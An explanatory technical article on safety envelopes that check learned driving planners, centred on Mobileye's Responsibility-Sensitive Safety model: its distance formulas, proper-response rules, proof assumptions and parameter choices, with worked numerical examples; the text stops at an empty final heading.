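# Rule-based safety envelopes around learned driving planners

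## Learned driving planners and the rules placed around them

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and programs to steer, accelerate and brake a car. In many of these systems, a neural network, a program trained on examples rather than written by hand, now proposes where the car should go next. A safety envelope is a set of explicit rules that separate software enforces on the network's proposals. If the network proposes to drive too close to the vehicle ahead, that software blocks the plan and the car brakes. The best-known rules of this kind belong to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe distances that the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017.

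### From sensors to steering

Older automated cars divide the work among modules that run in sequence, and the field still uses the names of those modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect raw signals. Perception turns the signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a van in the same lane, 45 metres ahead, moving at 20 metres per second. Localisation places the car on a map. Prediction forecasts where the van and other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, a path with a position and a speed for each moment of the next few seconds, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The sequence repeats many times a second, and each new plan replaces the previous one.

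Engineers can test perception offline by recording a drive, labeling what was there, and comparing the labels with the system's output. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, argues that planning is hard to test this way because other drivers respond to what the car does. A recording of a merge shows how traffic reacted to that merge, but not how the same drivers would have reacted to a bolder one.

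### Hand-written, learned and end-to-end planners

In a hand-written planner, engineers specify the behaviour themselves, including how much gap to leave, when to yield, and how to weigh a late lane change against a missed exit. Anyone with access to the code can look for the line that made the car wait. But the planner needs a great many rules because traffic has a "long tail", an effectively endless variety of rare situations. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, engineers may spend years adding rules for events that human drivers handle by intuition. Dividing the driving system into modules can also cause problems. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception module may improve its detection scores in ways that barely help the planner, and that the planner may work from a delayed or simplified picture that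 lacks information the sensors had captured.

A learned planner gets its behaviour from data. Training usually begins with imitation, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until its output resembles recorded human driving. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the planner acts, frequently in simulation, and receives a higher numerical reward for safe and smooth progress. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect imitation to produce something like a good human driver in common situations, and rely on reinforcement learning for rare ones. No line of code in the finished network sets a following distance, so the distance the car keeps depends on its training.

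In an end-to-end system, engineers train one model that takes in sensor data, often with a map and a route, and outputs either a trajectory or direct steering and speed commands. The training signal runs back from the driving result to the raw input, so the parts of the network that interpret camera images are also trained to improve the driving. Tesla adopted this approach with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, when, by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and does not specify an architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's own network has three distinct modules, and the training signal passes through all of them.

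Rules are easier to apply to a learned planner that outputs a trajectory than to one that outputs steering or throttle commands. Software can compare each future position in a trajectory with the lane edges, the speed limit and the other vehicles before the car follows it, whereas the effect of a steering or throttle command depends on the state of the car. Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end driving research.

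Merging the modules can also remove information that the envelope's rules need. A modular system lists nearby objects before it plans, but a fully merged network may never produce such a list. A rule about the distance to a van can't be applied without the van's position and speed, so if the network doesn't provide them, the envelope must get them from another source.

### Why the network's output carries no guarantee

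A network that drives well on average can still propose something dangerous at a particular moment. Training reduces the average error over a set of examples but does not limit the error in any single case, especially one unlike the examples. Driving makes this worse because errors compound. Guan and colleagues describe how a planner that drifts slightly from the human path reaches positions that are rare in its training data, where its errors grow until the car leaves its route or hits something. Inspecting the network does not show whether it will make such errors, because no readable rule corresponds to a given decision.

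Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how much testing it would take to prove statistically that a planner is safe. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Suppose a planner causes a fatal crash with probability *p* in each hour, and testers drive it for 1/*p* hours, just long enough to expect one crash. The chance that they see none is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*), which the paper proves is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For very small *p*, it is close to 37%. A planner that fails at the rate the testers hoped to rule out could therefore well finish the test without a fatal crash. For a risk of one in a billion per hour, at 30 miles an hour, the required distance is 30 billion miles, and the paper argues that testing would have to start over after any change to the planning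 code.

The paper chose its thousandfold target by borrowing from airbags and aviation, and Mobileye was offering its own model as the alternative to mileage. By the same arithmetic, matching the human rate would take 30 million miles, a distance Waymo has passed. Its latest safety report covers 271 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company produced these figures itself, but injury crashes are frequent enough to count, so the figures are good evidence about injuries. They are much weaker evidence about one-in-a-billion events, since 271 million miles is under 1% of the distance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for. Published research is in a weaker position than Waymo, since most of it provides "empirical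 safety improvements rather than formal guarantees", according to Guan and colleagues.

### The braking van

A car is following a van along a straight road, 45 metres behind it, with both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The van's brake lights come on, and it begins to slow at 3 m/s². The car's learned planner proposes holding 20 m/s for the next two seconds, which would bring the car closer to the van.

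A checker, a separate program that accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory, now steps through the plan. For each moment, it uses the RSS distance rule to compute the smallest gap that would let the car stop in time if the van suddenly braked as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The calculation here uses four illustrative assumptions. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The van brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

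| Time into the plan | Speed of the car | Speed of the van | Gap | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 45.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 17 m/s | 43.5 m | 47.3 m |
| 2 s | 20 m/s | 14 m/s | 39.0 m | 53.1 m |

The plan satisfies the rule at the start but breaks it after about 0.6 seconds. The actual gap shrinks slowly, but the minimum gap grows fast because a slower van needs less road to stop. The checker rejects the plan, and the car brakes.

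The rejected plan probably would not have led to a crash. If the van keeps slowing gently and the car starts to brake at 4 m/s² after the two seconds, the car stops about 22 metres behind it. The rule is there in case the van's driver brakes hard at the two-second mark. The van would then stop within 12 metres, leaving the car 51 metres of road when it needs 60. To protect against that rare hard stop, the envelope interrupts plans that would usually have ended safely.

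This scene depends on the distance rule, the checker, the fallback and perception. The distance rule is arithmetic, so any error in its inputs carries into the answer. The gap and the speeds come from perception. The half second and the 4 m/s² are assumptions about the rest of the car, which the checker and the brakes have to meet. On ice, the tyres cannot deliver 4 m/s², so the 40.4-metre result is wrong.

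The checker needs a rule to apply and a trajectory in a form it can read. It must also finish quickly, because any delay uses up part of the response time that the rule assumes. Checkers can use distance rules or other tests. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring learned driving models, lists RSS alongside monitors that compare a planner's trajectory with the predicted motion of the surrounding traffic.

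When the checker rejects a plan, a fallback has to slow the car down. The fallback is a simpler manoeuvre or planner that takes over, in this case plain braking in the lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore treats permission for a command and a feasible fallback as separate matters. A fallback works only if the checker calls on it while there is still room. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes methods that require the system to verify at every step that a valid trajectory to a safe state still exists. The car behind the van meets this condition at the moment of rejection, with 4.6 metres to spare even against the hardest braking that the rule assumes. One second into the rejected plan, it would not. Some designs do not require this check. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system that screens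 a planner's proposals, the car brakes conservatively when no candidate passes, without a verified plan for that braking.

The other three all depend on perception. If perception reports the van's speed as 20 m/s when the van has already slowed to 17, the calculated minimum gap one second into the plan is 40.4 metres instead of 47.3, so a gap of 43.5 metres looks safe and the fallback never starts. Even if the fallback did start, it would act on the same wrong data. *Physical AI* warns that shared failures of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the permission and the fallback. Designers can use the rule to identify which perception errors matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort. Here, the 3 m/s error in the van's speed reverses the rule's verdict, but an error about its colour would not.

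### With a driver and without one

What the envelope has to achieve depends on whether a person can take over if the system fails. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the human and the system. At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports a human who is still the driver. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that someone who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 car drives itself within specific limits but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no one to take over within the area it serves.

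The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for what, and they are a poor guide to skill. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe "L2++" systems that can drive nearly an entire city trip while the human only supervises. Automatic emergency braking may feel to a passenger much like the envelope's intervention behind the van, but it falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

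In a supervised car, a driver who sees a van ahead braking can brake too, even if the checker has wrongly accepted the planner's plan, and can press the accelerator if the car brakes for no reason. A driverless car has no driver to correct the checker's mistakes, and its fallback must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, without human help.

Supervised systems are far more common than driverless ones. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports a 70.5% penetration rate for Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles, while Infobae puts Waymo's driverless fleet at about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities. Regulators have begun to write requirements for situations in which no human will step in. The Chinese standard, which applies to Levels 3 and 4 from July 2027, covers how minimum-risk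 strategies are triggered and executed.

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale. Sceptics argue that hand-written limits cannot keep up with learned driving. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has said of the company's earlier modular approach that "codifying human values was really difficult".

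## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines a safe distance and a proper response

Elluswamy argued that human values are hard to write into code. RSS tries to do this for one of them, the care that drivers owe each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the idea from tort law, which determines who must pay for harm and requires people to use "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt others. The law does not define reasonable care in metres or seconds, and courts judge it case by case, usually after a crash. RSS sets numbers in advance so that software can apply them while the car is moving.

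### Why the model gives up absolute safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no crash can follow it at any later time. They show that no action in ordinary driving meets this standard. Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with one vehicle close ahead, one close behind and one on each side. If the vehicle on the left swerves right, the car cannot avoid a crash, even though its planner did nothing wrong. A rule against being boxed in would keep the car off the motorway entirely, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe as "staying in the parking lot".

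RSS therefore aims more modestly for a car that never causes a crash and drives carefully enough to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It defines "reasonable" through limits on how other drivers behave. The car may assume that they will stay within these limits, and must be ready for anything they do inside them.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to define reasonable care in a way that matches human judgement, lets the car keep moving in real traffic, and can be verified by engineers. These aims conflict. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would be careful, but it would wait a very long time at the end of a busy slip road. Verification is difficult because a harmless-looking action now might make a crash unavoidable much later, which "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" compares to a butterfly effect. To find out, engineers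 would have to trace every action far into the future. The definitions avoid this by ensuring that a car which meets the rules at one moment always has a way to keep meeting them.

The final version of the paper turns reasonable care into five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Never cut in without leaving enough room.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
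5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The fourth version of the RSS paper had four rules, while Mobileye now lists five on its website. Some definitions also changed between versions. The paper now calls the moment when a situation turns dangerous the "danger threshold" instead of the "blame time", although the old name remains in a few places. It also no longer includes a speed formula for streets where parked cars may hide pedestrians. Anyone comparing two programs that "implement RSS" needs to know which version each one follows.

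### The distance to the car ahead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety calculates the minimum gap behind the braking van for a worst case. In this case, the van brakes as hard as it can, while the car speeds up during its response time and then brakes as gently as the rule allows.

Let *v* be the speed of the car and *u* the speed of the van. The response time is ρ, and the car's greatest acceleration during it is *a*. The car's minimum braking is *b*, and the van's maximum braking is *B*. The minimum gap is then:

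*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

The two fractions are stopping distances. A vehicle that starts braking at speed *w* and loses *b* metres per second every second stops after *w*/*b* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *w*/2, so it covers *w*²/(2*b*) metres. With both vehicles at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the van, the parts come out as follows:

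| Part | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ρ | Travel at the current speed before the brakes act | 10.0 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating in that time | 0.25 m |
| (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) | The car's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| *u*² / (2*B*) | The van's braking distance, which the car can subtract | 25.0 m |

The car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the van needs 25, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres. The two-second rule taught to new drivers gives a similar gap of 40 metres at this speed. Mobileye presents its formula as a replacement for that rule. Unlike the rule, the formula takes the van's speed into account. If the van were moving faster than about 32 m/s, its stopping distance would exceed the car's and the formula would give a negative number, in which case RSS sets the minimum gap to zero.

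The car's braking distance is by far the largest part of the safe distance, and it grows with the square of the speed. The van's assumed braking also matters a good deal. If the car had to assume the van could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the car would have to stay 65.4 metres behind any vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

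The formula compares only the vehicles' final positions, so it also has to be shown that they don't touch earlier. The van brakes harder than the car, so once their speeds are equal, the van is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. This works only if *b* is smaller than *B*, as the paper assumes. The condition fails if, for example, the vehicle ahead is a heavy lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the car behind can count on 8 m/s². With the lorry at 20 m/s and the car at 30 m/s, the formula gives 25.3 metres, but the car needs 26.9 metres to avoid touching the lorry, because the gap is smallest while both are still moving. Software that uses more realistic braking limits for each type of vehicle therefore also needs to check the gap while both vehicles are moving.

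RSS adds the stopping distances of two vehicles heading towards each other, because both vehicles use up part of the gap as they stop. The vehicle on the wrong side of the road, such as one that is overtaking, must brake harder than the one in its proper lane. If both are doing 20 m/s, and the required braking is 4 m/s² for the overtaking car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the minimum gap is about 149 metres.

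### Sideways distance and dangerous situations

Cars in neighbouring lanes are often much less than 40 metres apart lengthwise, and nobody considers that dangerous, so RSS also defines a safe distance across the road. This is the smallest gap that would still leave a small margin between the cars if both accelerated sideways towards each other during the response time and then braked sideways until they stopped drifting.

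If a car is moving sideways towards the other at speed *w*, and reaches *w′* = *w* + *a*ρ by the end of the response time ρ, it covers ρ(*w* + *w′*)/2 + *w′*²/(2*b*) before its sideways motion stops. Here *a* and *b* are the sideways acceleration and braking limits, which are much smaller than the lengthwise ones. The minimum sideways distance is the sum of the distances both cars cover, plus the margin μ.

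For example, let the sideways acceleration be 0.2 m/s², the sideways braking 0.8 m/s² and the margin 10 centimetres, with the response time still 0.5 seconds. A car in the left lane starts to drift right at 1 m/s, while the car in the right lane holds its line. The drifting car could move 1.28 metres sideways before its drift stops, and the other could move 3 centimetres toward it. With the margin, the minimum sideways distance is 1.41 metres.

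RSS also uses the margin to decide whether a car is moving sideways. No moving car holds a perfectly constant sideways position, so RSS treats the sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its line before straying more than half the margin to either side. Otherwise every small steering correction would count as a manoeuvre. RSS measures sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that follows the edge line of a widening lane is not moving sideways under RSS, even though it is getting farther from the lane's centre.

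A situation is dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both below their minimums. A crash requires both distances to reach zero, so keeping either one above its minimum prevents danger. For example, two cars side by side in separate lanes are not in danger, and neither is a car 60 metres behind another in the same lane.

The danger threshold is the moment when the lengthwise and sideways distances are first both unsafe. Each car must then follow limits that RSS calls the proper response, which depend on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the car behind may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car in front may brake, but no harder than *B*. If it was the sideways distance, each car must brake its sideways movement to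 zero after the response time, and may then move sideways only away from the other car.

The proper response sets limits within which the planner remains free. The required braking also starts later than summaries of RSS suggest. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) says the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum. Under the paper's definition, the car could still be accelerating half a second later, and the distance formula already includes the distance it travels in that time.

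### A car that cuts in 15 metres ahead

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s in the right lane. Another car is driving at the same speed in the left lane, with its rear bumper 15 metres ahead of the car's front bumper. That lengthwise gap is unsafe because the minimum is 40.4 metres. But the sideways distance is safe, so the situation is not dangerous and the car can carry on as before.

The other car now begins to move right at 1 m/s. The danger threshold is reached when the sideways gap falls below 1.41 metres, because both distances are then unsafe. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the proper response is sideways. The other car must stop its drift after half a second. The car in the right lane is not drifting, so it only has to avoid moving left. At this stage, the basic rule does not require it to brake.

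If the other driver completes the lane change anyway, he has broken the proper response and RSS makes him responsible for any crash. If he had moved over 45 metres ahead, the lane change would have been legitimate, because the lengthwise distance would still have been safe when the sideways distance became unsafe. If he later braked and the gap fell below the minimum, the lengthwise distance would have become unsafe last, so the car behind would have to brake.

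Rule five applies to the car that was cut off. When another road user fails to respond properly, the car must make an evasive manoeuvre if it can find one that meets the paper's conditions. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision, assuming the other vehicle keeps its current acceleration or, if it is slowing, stops and stays stopped. The situation must no longer be dangerous when the manoeuvre ends. The manoeuvre must also start within the car's proper response to all other road users, so that it does not cause another collision.

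Mild braking is enough in this case. If the other car holds 20 m/s and the car behind brakes at 2 m/s², its speed falls to about 16 m/s after two seconds, and the gap grows to 19 metres. That is the minimum safe gap at those speeds, so the danger is over. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a white paper that applies RSS to crash types collected by the US road safety agency, also predicts only moderate braking from a car in this position.

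Mobileye's accounts of rule five differ on whether the car may break traffic law to avoid a crash. In 2019, Mobileye required the car to avoid the crash if it could do so "safely and legally". Its current page allows the car to cross lane lines or use the shoulder, because avoiding a crash comes first. The paper calls an acceptable evasive manoeuvre "legal", but defines the word only by limits on acceleration and duties to other road users. A company that writes rule five into software has to decide for itself whether the car may cross a solid white line to avoid a crash.

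### Right of way at a junction

At a crossing, where two cars follow different routes, it isn't obvious which car is in front. RSS defines the car in front as the one with less distance left to the area where the routes overlap. It then gives three ways for the lengthwise distance to be safe.

The car without priority can often still stop before the junction. At 10 m/s, assuming the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, it needs 20.4 metres to stop. While it is farther away, the car on the main road can drive normally. If the car without priority comes closer without stopping, it has failed to make the proper response.

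If a car without priority enters the junction ahead of a car on the main road that has room to stop, the car on the main road must brake, even though the law gives it priority. At 20 m/s, it needs about 65 metres to stop if the other car stops in its path. Mobileye describes this rule as "right of way is given, not taken". The rule also applies at traffic lights. A green light gives priority to a route, but a car must still brake for a vehicle that is stuck in the junction when the light turns green.

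In other cases, such as a car creeping over the line at a stop sign, RSS calculates the time span in which each car could reach the point where their paths cross. The distance is safe if the two spans do not overlap. If they begin to overlap, both cars have to brake lengthwise and sideways.

The rule about yielding also helps a self-driving car merge from a side road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the car to be able to pull out whenever traffic on the main road can stop in time, since in dense traffic it might otherwise wait forever. But if the car pulls out with just enough room and a human driver on the main road fails to brake, RSS blames only the human. Mobileye concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It answers that RSS will never clear the self-driving car where human judgement would blame it, because a self-driving car with priority always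 yields when it can. That holds when the self-driving car is on the main road, but Mobileye's answer does not cover the case where the self-driving car is the one that pulled out, which the same rule clears of blame.

Where there are no lanes to measure along, as in a car park, RSS assumes that a braking car will stay close to the arc set by its steering, and it compares the possible arcs of the two vehicles.

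### Pedestrians who are out of sight

RSS treats pedestrians the same way, with different numbers. For a person standing in a residential street, it considers every direction they might move. With a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing with a light, the light determines priority, so a car with a green light may assume that someone waiting on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out anyway, the car must stop if it can, but it is not responsible for the collision if they stepped out too late for it to stop.

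The paper and the white paper both give a safe distance of roughly 15 metres for a child running at 10 km/h, supposedly from the same values. The distance formula gives only a little over 5 metres with those values. The error is on the cautious side, but the published examples still need checking before anyone copies their numbers into software.

The hard case is a child whom nobody can see. In the example that Mobileye uses, a car passes a row of parked vehicles, and its camera can first see a child who runs out when the child's path is only 0.3 metres ahead. To be certain of stopping, the car has to be slow enough that its response and its braking together fit into the road that remains. If that road is *x* metres long, and the car does not accelerate while it responds, then *v*ρ + *v*²/(2*b*) must not exceed *x*. Solving for the speed gives:

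*v* = *b*(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2*x*/*b*))

The paper's fourth version contained this speed formula. With braking of 4 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds, a car that has 5 metres to stop may drive at 4.6 m/s, or about 17 km/h. With only 0.3 metres, the limit is about 0.5 m/s, slower than walking. Mobileye likewise concludes that the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even if it kept 5 metres to the side of the parked cars, and rejects this as far too defensive.

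Mobileye's white paper therefore tests whether the car is to blame for a collision, rather than whether it was certain to stop in time. To avoid blame, the car must have been driving at a reasonable speed for the street. Once the child is visible, it must not accelerate, and it must brake until it stops or the collision happens. Its average speed from when the child becomes visible until then must be lower than the child's. This last condition is strict. Suppose a car is doing 8 m/s when a child appears 6 metres ahead, running at 2.8 m/s. The car responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², but it covers the 6 metres in under 0.8 seconds. Its average speed is nearly three times the child's, so it is at fault.

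The paper's final version contains neither this test nor the speed formula. Instead, the car assumes that any hidden spot may contain a road user, but only one moving at a reasonable speed, within limits that depend on the place, the priority rules and the road layout. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. If the child does, the car must respond as soon as it can see them, swerving if possible.

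This makes the rule more flexible but much less definite. The formula tied the car's speed to a measurable distance, whereas the protection now depends on the maximum sideways speed someone has entered for a hidden pedestrian on that street. Mobileye wrote in 2019 that drivers should expect people to step out near a school but not on a main road, which suggests that the limits would vary by location. But if the entry for a residential street is zero, RSS allows a car to pass a row of parked vans at the speed limit, and under its definitions the car is not at fault if it hits a child who runs out.

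### How the proof works

Mobileye's main claim for RSS is that engineers can prove safety properties about it. The proof for a single lane is by induction. It shows that the car starts in a safe situation and that, from any safe situation, it reaches the next one without hitting the vehicle ahead.

The car starts from a standstill, and proper response forbids it to set off while the gap is unsafe, so the gap is safe when it begins to move. If the gap never becomes unsafe, there is no crash, because the gap would have to fall below the minimum before it could reach zero. If the gap does become unsafe, it was at the minimum just before. That minimum is by definition enough road for the car to respond, brake at 4 m/s² and stop, even if the van brakes at 8 m/s². The car must now do this, or something more cautious, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait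 until the gap is safe before it moves off. Either way, it reaches another safe situation without a collision, and the same reasoning applies again.

Each step relies on assumptions that the proof cannot establish. The van must not brake harder than 8 m/s² and must not reverse. The car must respond within half a second, accelerate no faster than 2 m/s² in that time, and then brake at 4 m/s² or more. Its software must also have accurate values for the gap and both speeds. In the worst case, the car uses all 65.4 metres of road available and stops just short of the van's bumper. If the van brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 2.8 metres shorter, and the car hits it at about 17 km/h.

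In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), outside computer scientists rebuilt RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software controls physical motion. They proved that the model prevents lengthwise collisions and is optimal in that direction, but they did not cover sideways movement. They also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so that they could find where simulated cars departed from the model.

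For several lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same induction to every pair of cars. This requires the much stronger assumption that both cars in each pair respond properly. On a single lane, a car can by itself avoid hitting the van ahead, as long as the van stays within its limits. With lane changes, the car also depends on its neighbours to stop drifting when they should.

The automated car can check each nearby vehicle separately because each one only limits what the car may do, and the car can obey all the limits by taking the strictest in each direction. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. For example, a van ahead might require braking of at least 4 m/s², a slower vehicle farther on might require at least 5 m/s², and a car on the left might rule out any movement to the left. Because of the car behind, the automated car must also not brake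 harder than 8 m/s², which leaves a range of 5 to 8 m/s². The lower and upper limits are always compatible as long as the minimum required braking is less than the maximum allowed.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has to leave out some sensible-sounding duties so that a car's duties toward different vehicles never conflict. One example is a rule that the car in front should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. A car with a tailgater behind it and a braking van ahead would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Software could resolve such conflicts only by considering all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

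The proof is less complete for more complicated roads. For junctions, the paper states that the induction still holds and that this is easy to verify, but does not include the steps. For hidden road users, it argues that if two vehicles cannot see each other, a third must be between them, and the third vehicle's proper response keeps the other two apart. This covers a view blocked by a bus in the next lane, but not one blocked by a building at a corner, because a building does not respond to anyone. The written proof does not discuss buildings, although the speed limits for hidden vehicles are meant for such corners.

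*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a more general objection. RSS is written as equations of motion, but its rules are about obligations and permissions, which nobody had stated in a formal logic. The paper argues that without such a logic, the rules' logical consequences cannot be derived. It supplies one, but leaves out the motion of the cars entirely. Neither this work nor the KeYmaera X proof verifies the whole of RSS as it would run in a car on a city street.

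### What the proof promises

The proof covers planning, meaning whether the car makes safe decisions when everything else works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate this from hardware failures and software bugs, for which the car industry already has standards, and treat perception errors with a separate argument about redundant sensors. The definitions do not depend on how the planner works, so a neural network, a hand-written program or a human driver can follow a proper response. This makes it possible to enforce the rules from outside a learned planner.

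The promise concerns blame. RSS defines a road user as responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly. A car that always responds properly is never responsible, but this follows from the definition and does not indicate how often the car will crash. RSS also has two substantial results: such a car will not run into a vehicle ahead that keeps to the assumptions, and no collisions would occur if everyone on the road responded properly. The RSS paper calls the second result "utopia", and it has little bearing on a road where most of the drivers are human.

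A car can crash without being at fault, for example when it is boxed in or a distracted driver hits it from behind. If a car is doing 20 m/s and another swerves in 3 metres ahead at 10 m/s, the first car would need a gap of more than 6 metres to match speeds without a collision, even if it braked at 8 m/s² without any delay. If the next lane is occupied, it cannot avoid the crash, and rule five requires nothing more of it.

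The evidence so far on whether people would agree with RSS about blame comes from Mobileye. Its white paper starts from 37 types of crash that represent about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in the United States. It leaves out those that involve only one vehicle, such as a loss of control, and goes through the rest to show that RSS blames the same party a person would. But Mobileye itself judged both whom RSS would blame and whom a person would blame. A fairer test would ask people who do not know the formulas to assign blame from crash descriptions, and compare their answers with those RSS gives.

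Some crashes have no responsible party under RSS. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s, and the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that it had hidden from the follower's view. The follower has kept its distance but now has too little road to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car at this speed needs 45 metres to stop, even when braking at 10 m/s², and they observe that ordinary motorway traffic often keeps much smaller gaps. They therefore let the follower assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. When that assumption fails and the next lane is full, the follower hits the stationary vehicle from behind without being responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can blame him for it.

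## Choosing the numbers in the safety formulas

The RSS proof works for any braking limits and any response time, as long as the real vehicles stay within them, so someone has to choose the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that no rule can ensure future safety without assumptions about what other vehicles will do. In the formula, the braking limits and response time are those assumptions.

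### Changing one value

With the car and the van both at 20 m/s, the minimum gap was 40.4 metres. The table below changes one value at a time, keeping the others fixed. The last column shows how many vehicles per hour a lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Changed value | Minimum gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Car brakes at no less than 6 m/s², instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
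| Car brakes at no less than 3 m/s², instead of 4 | 58.8 m | 1,130 |
| Van brakes at up to 12 m/s², instead of 8 | 48.7 m | 1,340 |
| Car responds in 1 second, instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m | 1,800 |

The car's own minimum braking is the weakest braking it will ever deliver, so the value shouldn't be raised just because a good car on a dry road can brake much harder than 6 m/s². Suppose engineers enter 6, but the road is wet and the car manages only 4 when the van brakes at 8. Starting from 22 metres back, the car hits the stopped van at about 44 km/h.

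A value of 3 m/s² is much easier to guarantee, but the lane then carries 29% fewer vehicles than it does at 4 m/s². The longer gap also attracts other drivers, and one who moves into the middle of a 58.8-metre gap leaves the car with about 27 metres. That driver is at fault under RSS, but rule five still requires the car to drop back if it can. Travelling 2 m/s slower than the traffic, the car needs around 16 seconds to reopen the gap, and by then another driver may have moved in. Fewer drivers would try to enter a 22-metre gap, because it would leave only 8.5 metres at each end, but those who did would leave the car very little room.

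The same number also determines how the car brakes. The proper response requires at least the braking that the formula assumes, so a car with 6 m/s² in its formula must brake that hard even when the gap is only a metre too short. For driver assistance, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, replaced constant braking with a general braking profile, meaning any agreed curve of speed over time, and showed that the guarantee carries over. In their preferred profile, the braking builds up at a limited rate *j*, known as jerk. A car at a steady speed *v* reaches its full braking *b* after *T* = *b*/*j* seconds and stops after:

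*v**T* − *j**T*³/6 + (*v* − ½*j**T*²)² / (2*b*)

With a jerk of 2 m/s³ and full braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 69.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Subtracting the van's 25-metre stopping distance leaves a minimum gap of 44.3 metres, about 4 metres more than before, without any allowance for response time. In return, a false alarm slows the car gently instead of jolting it, so developers can let the system react to less certain detections.

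### Where the usual values come from

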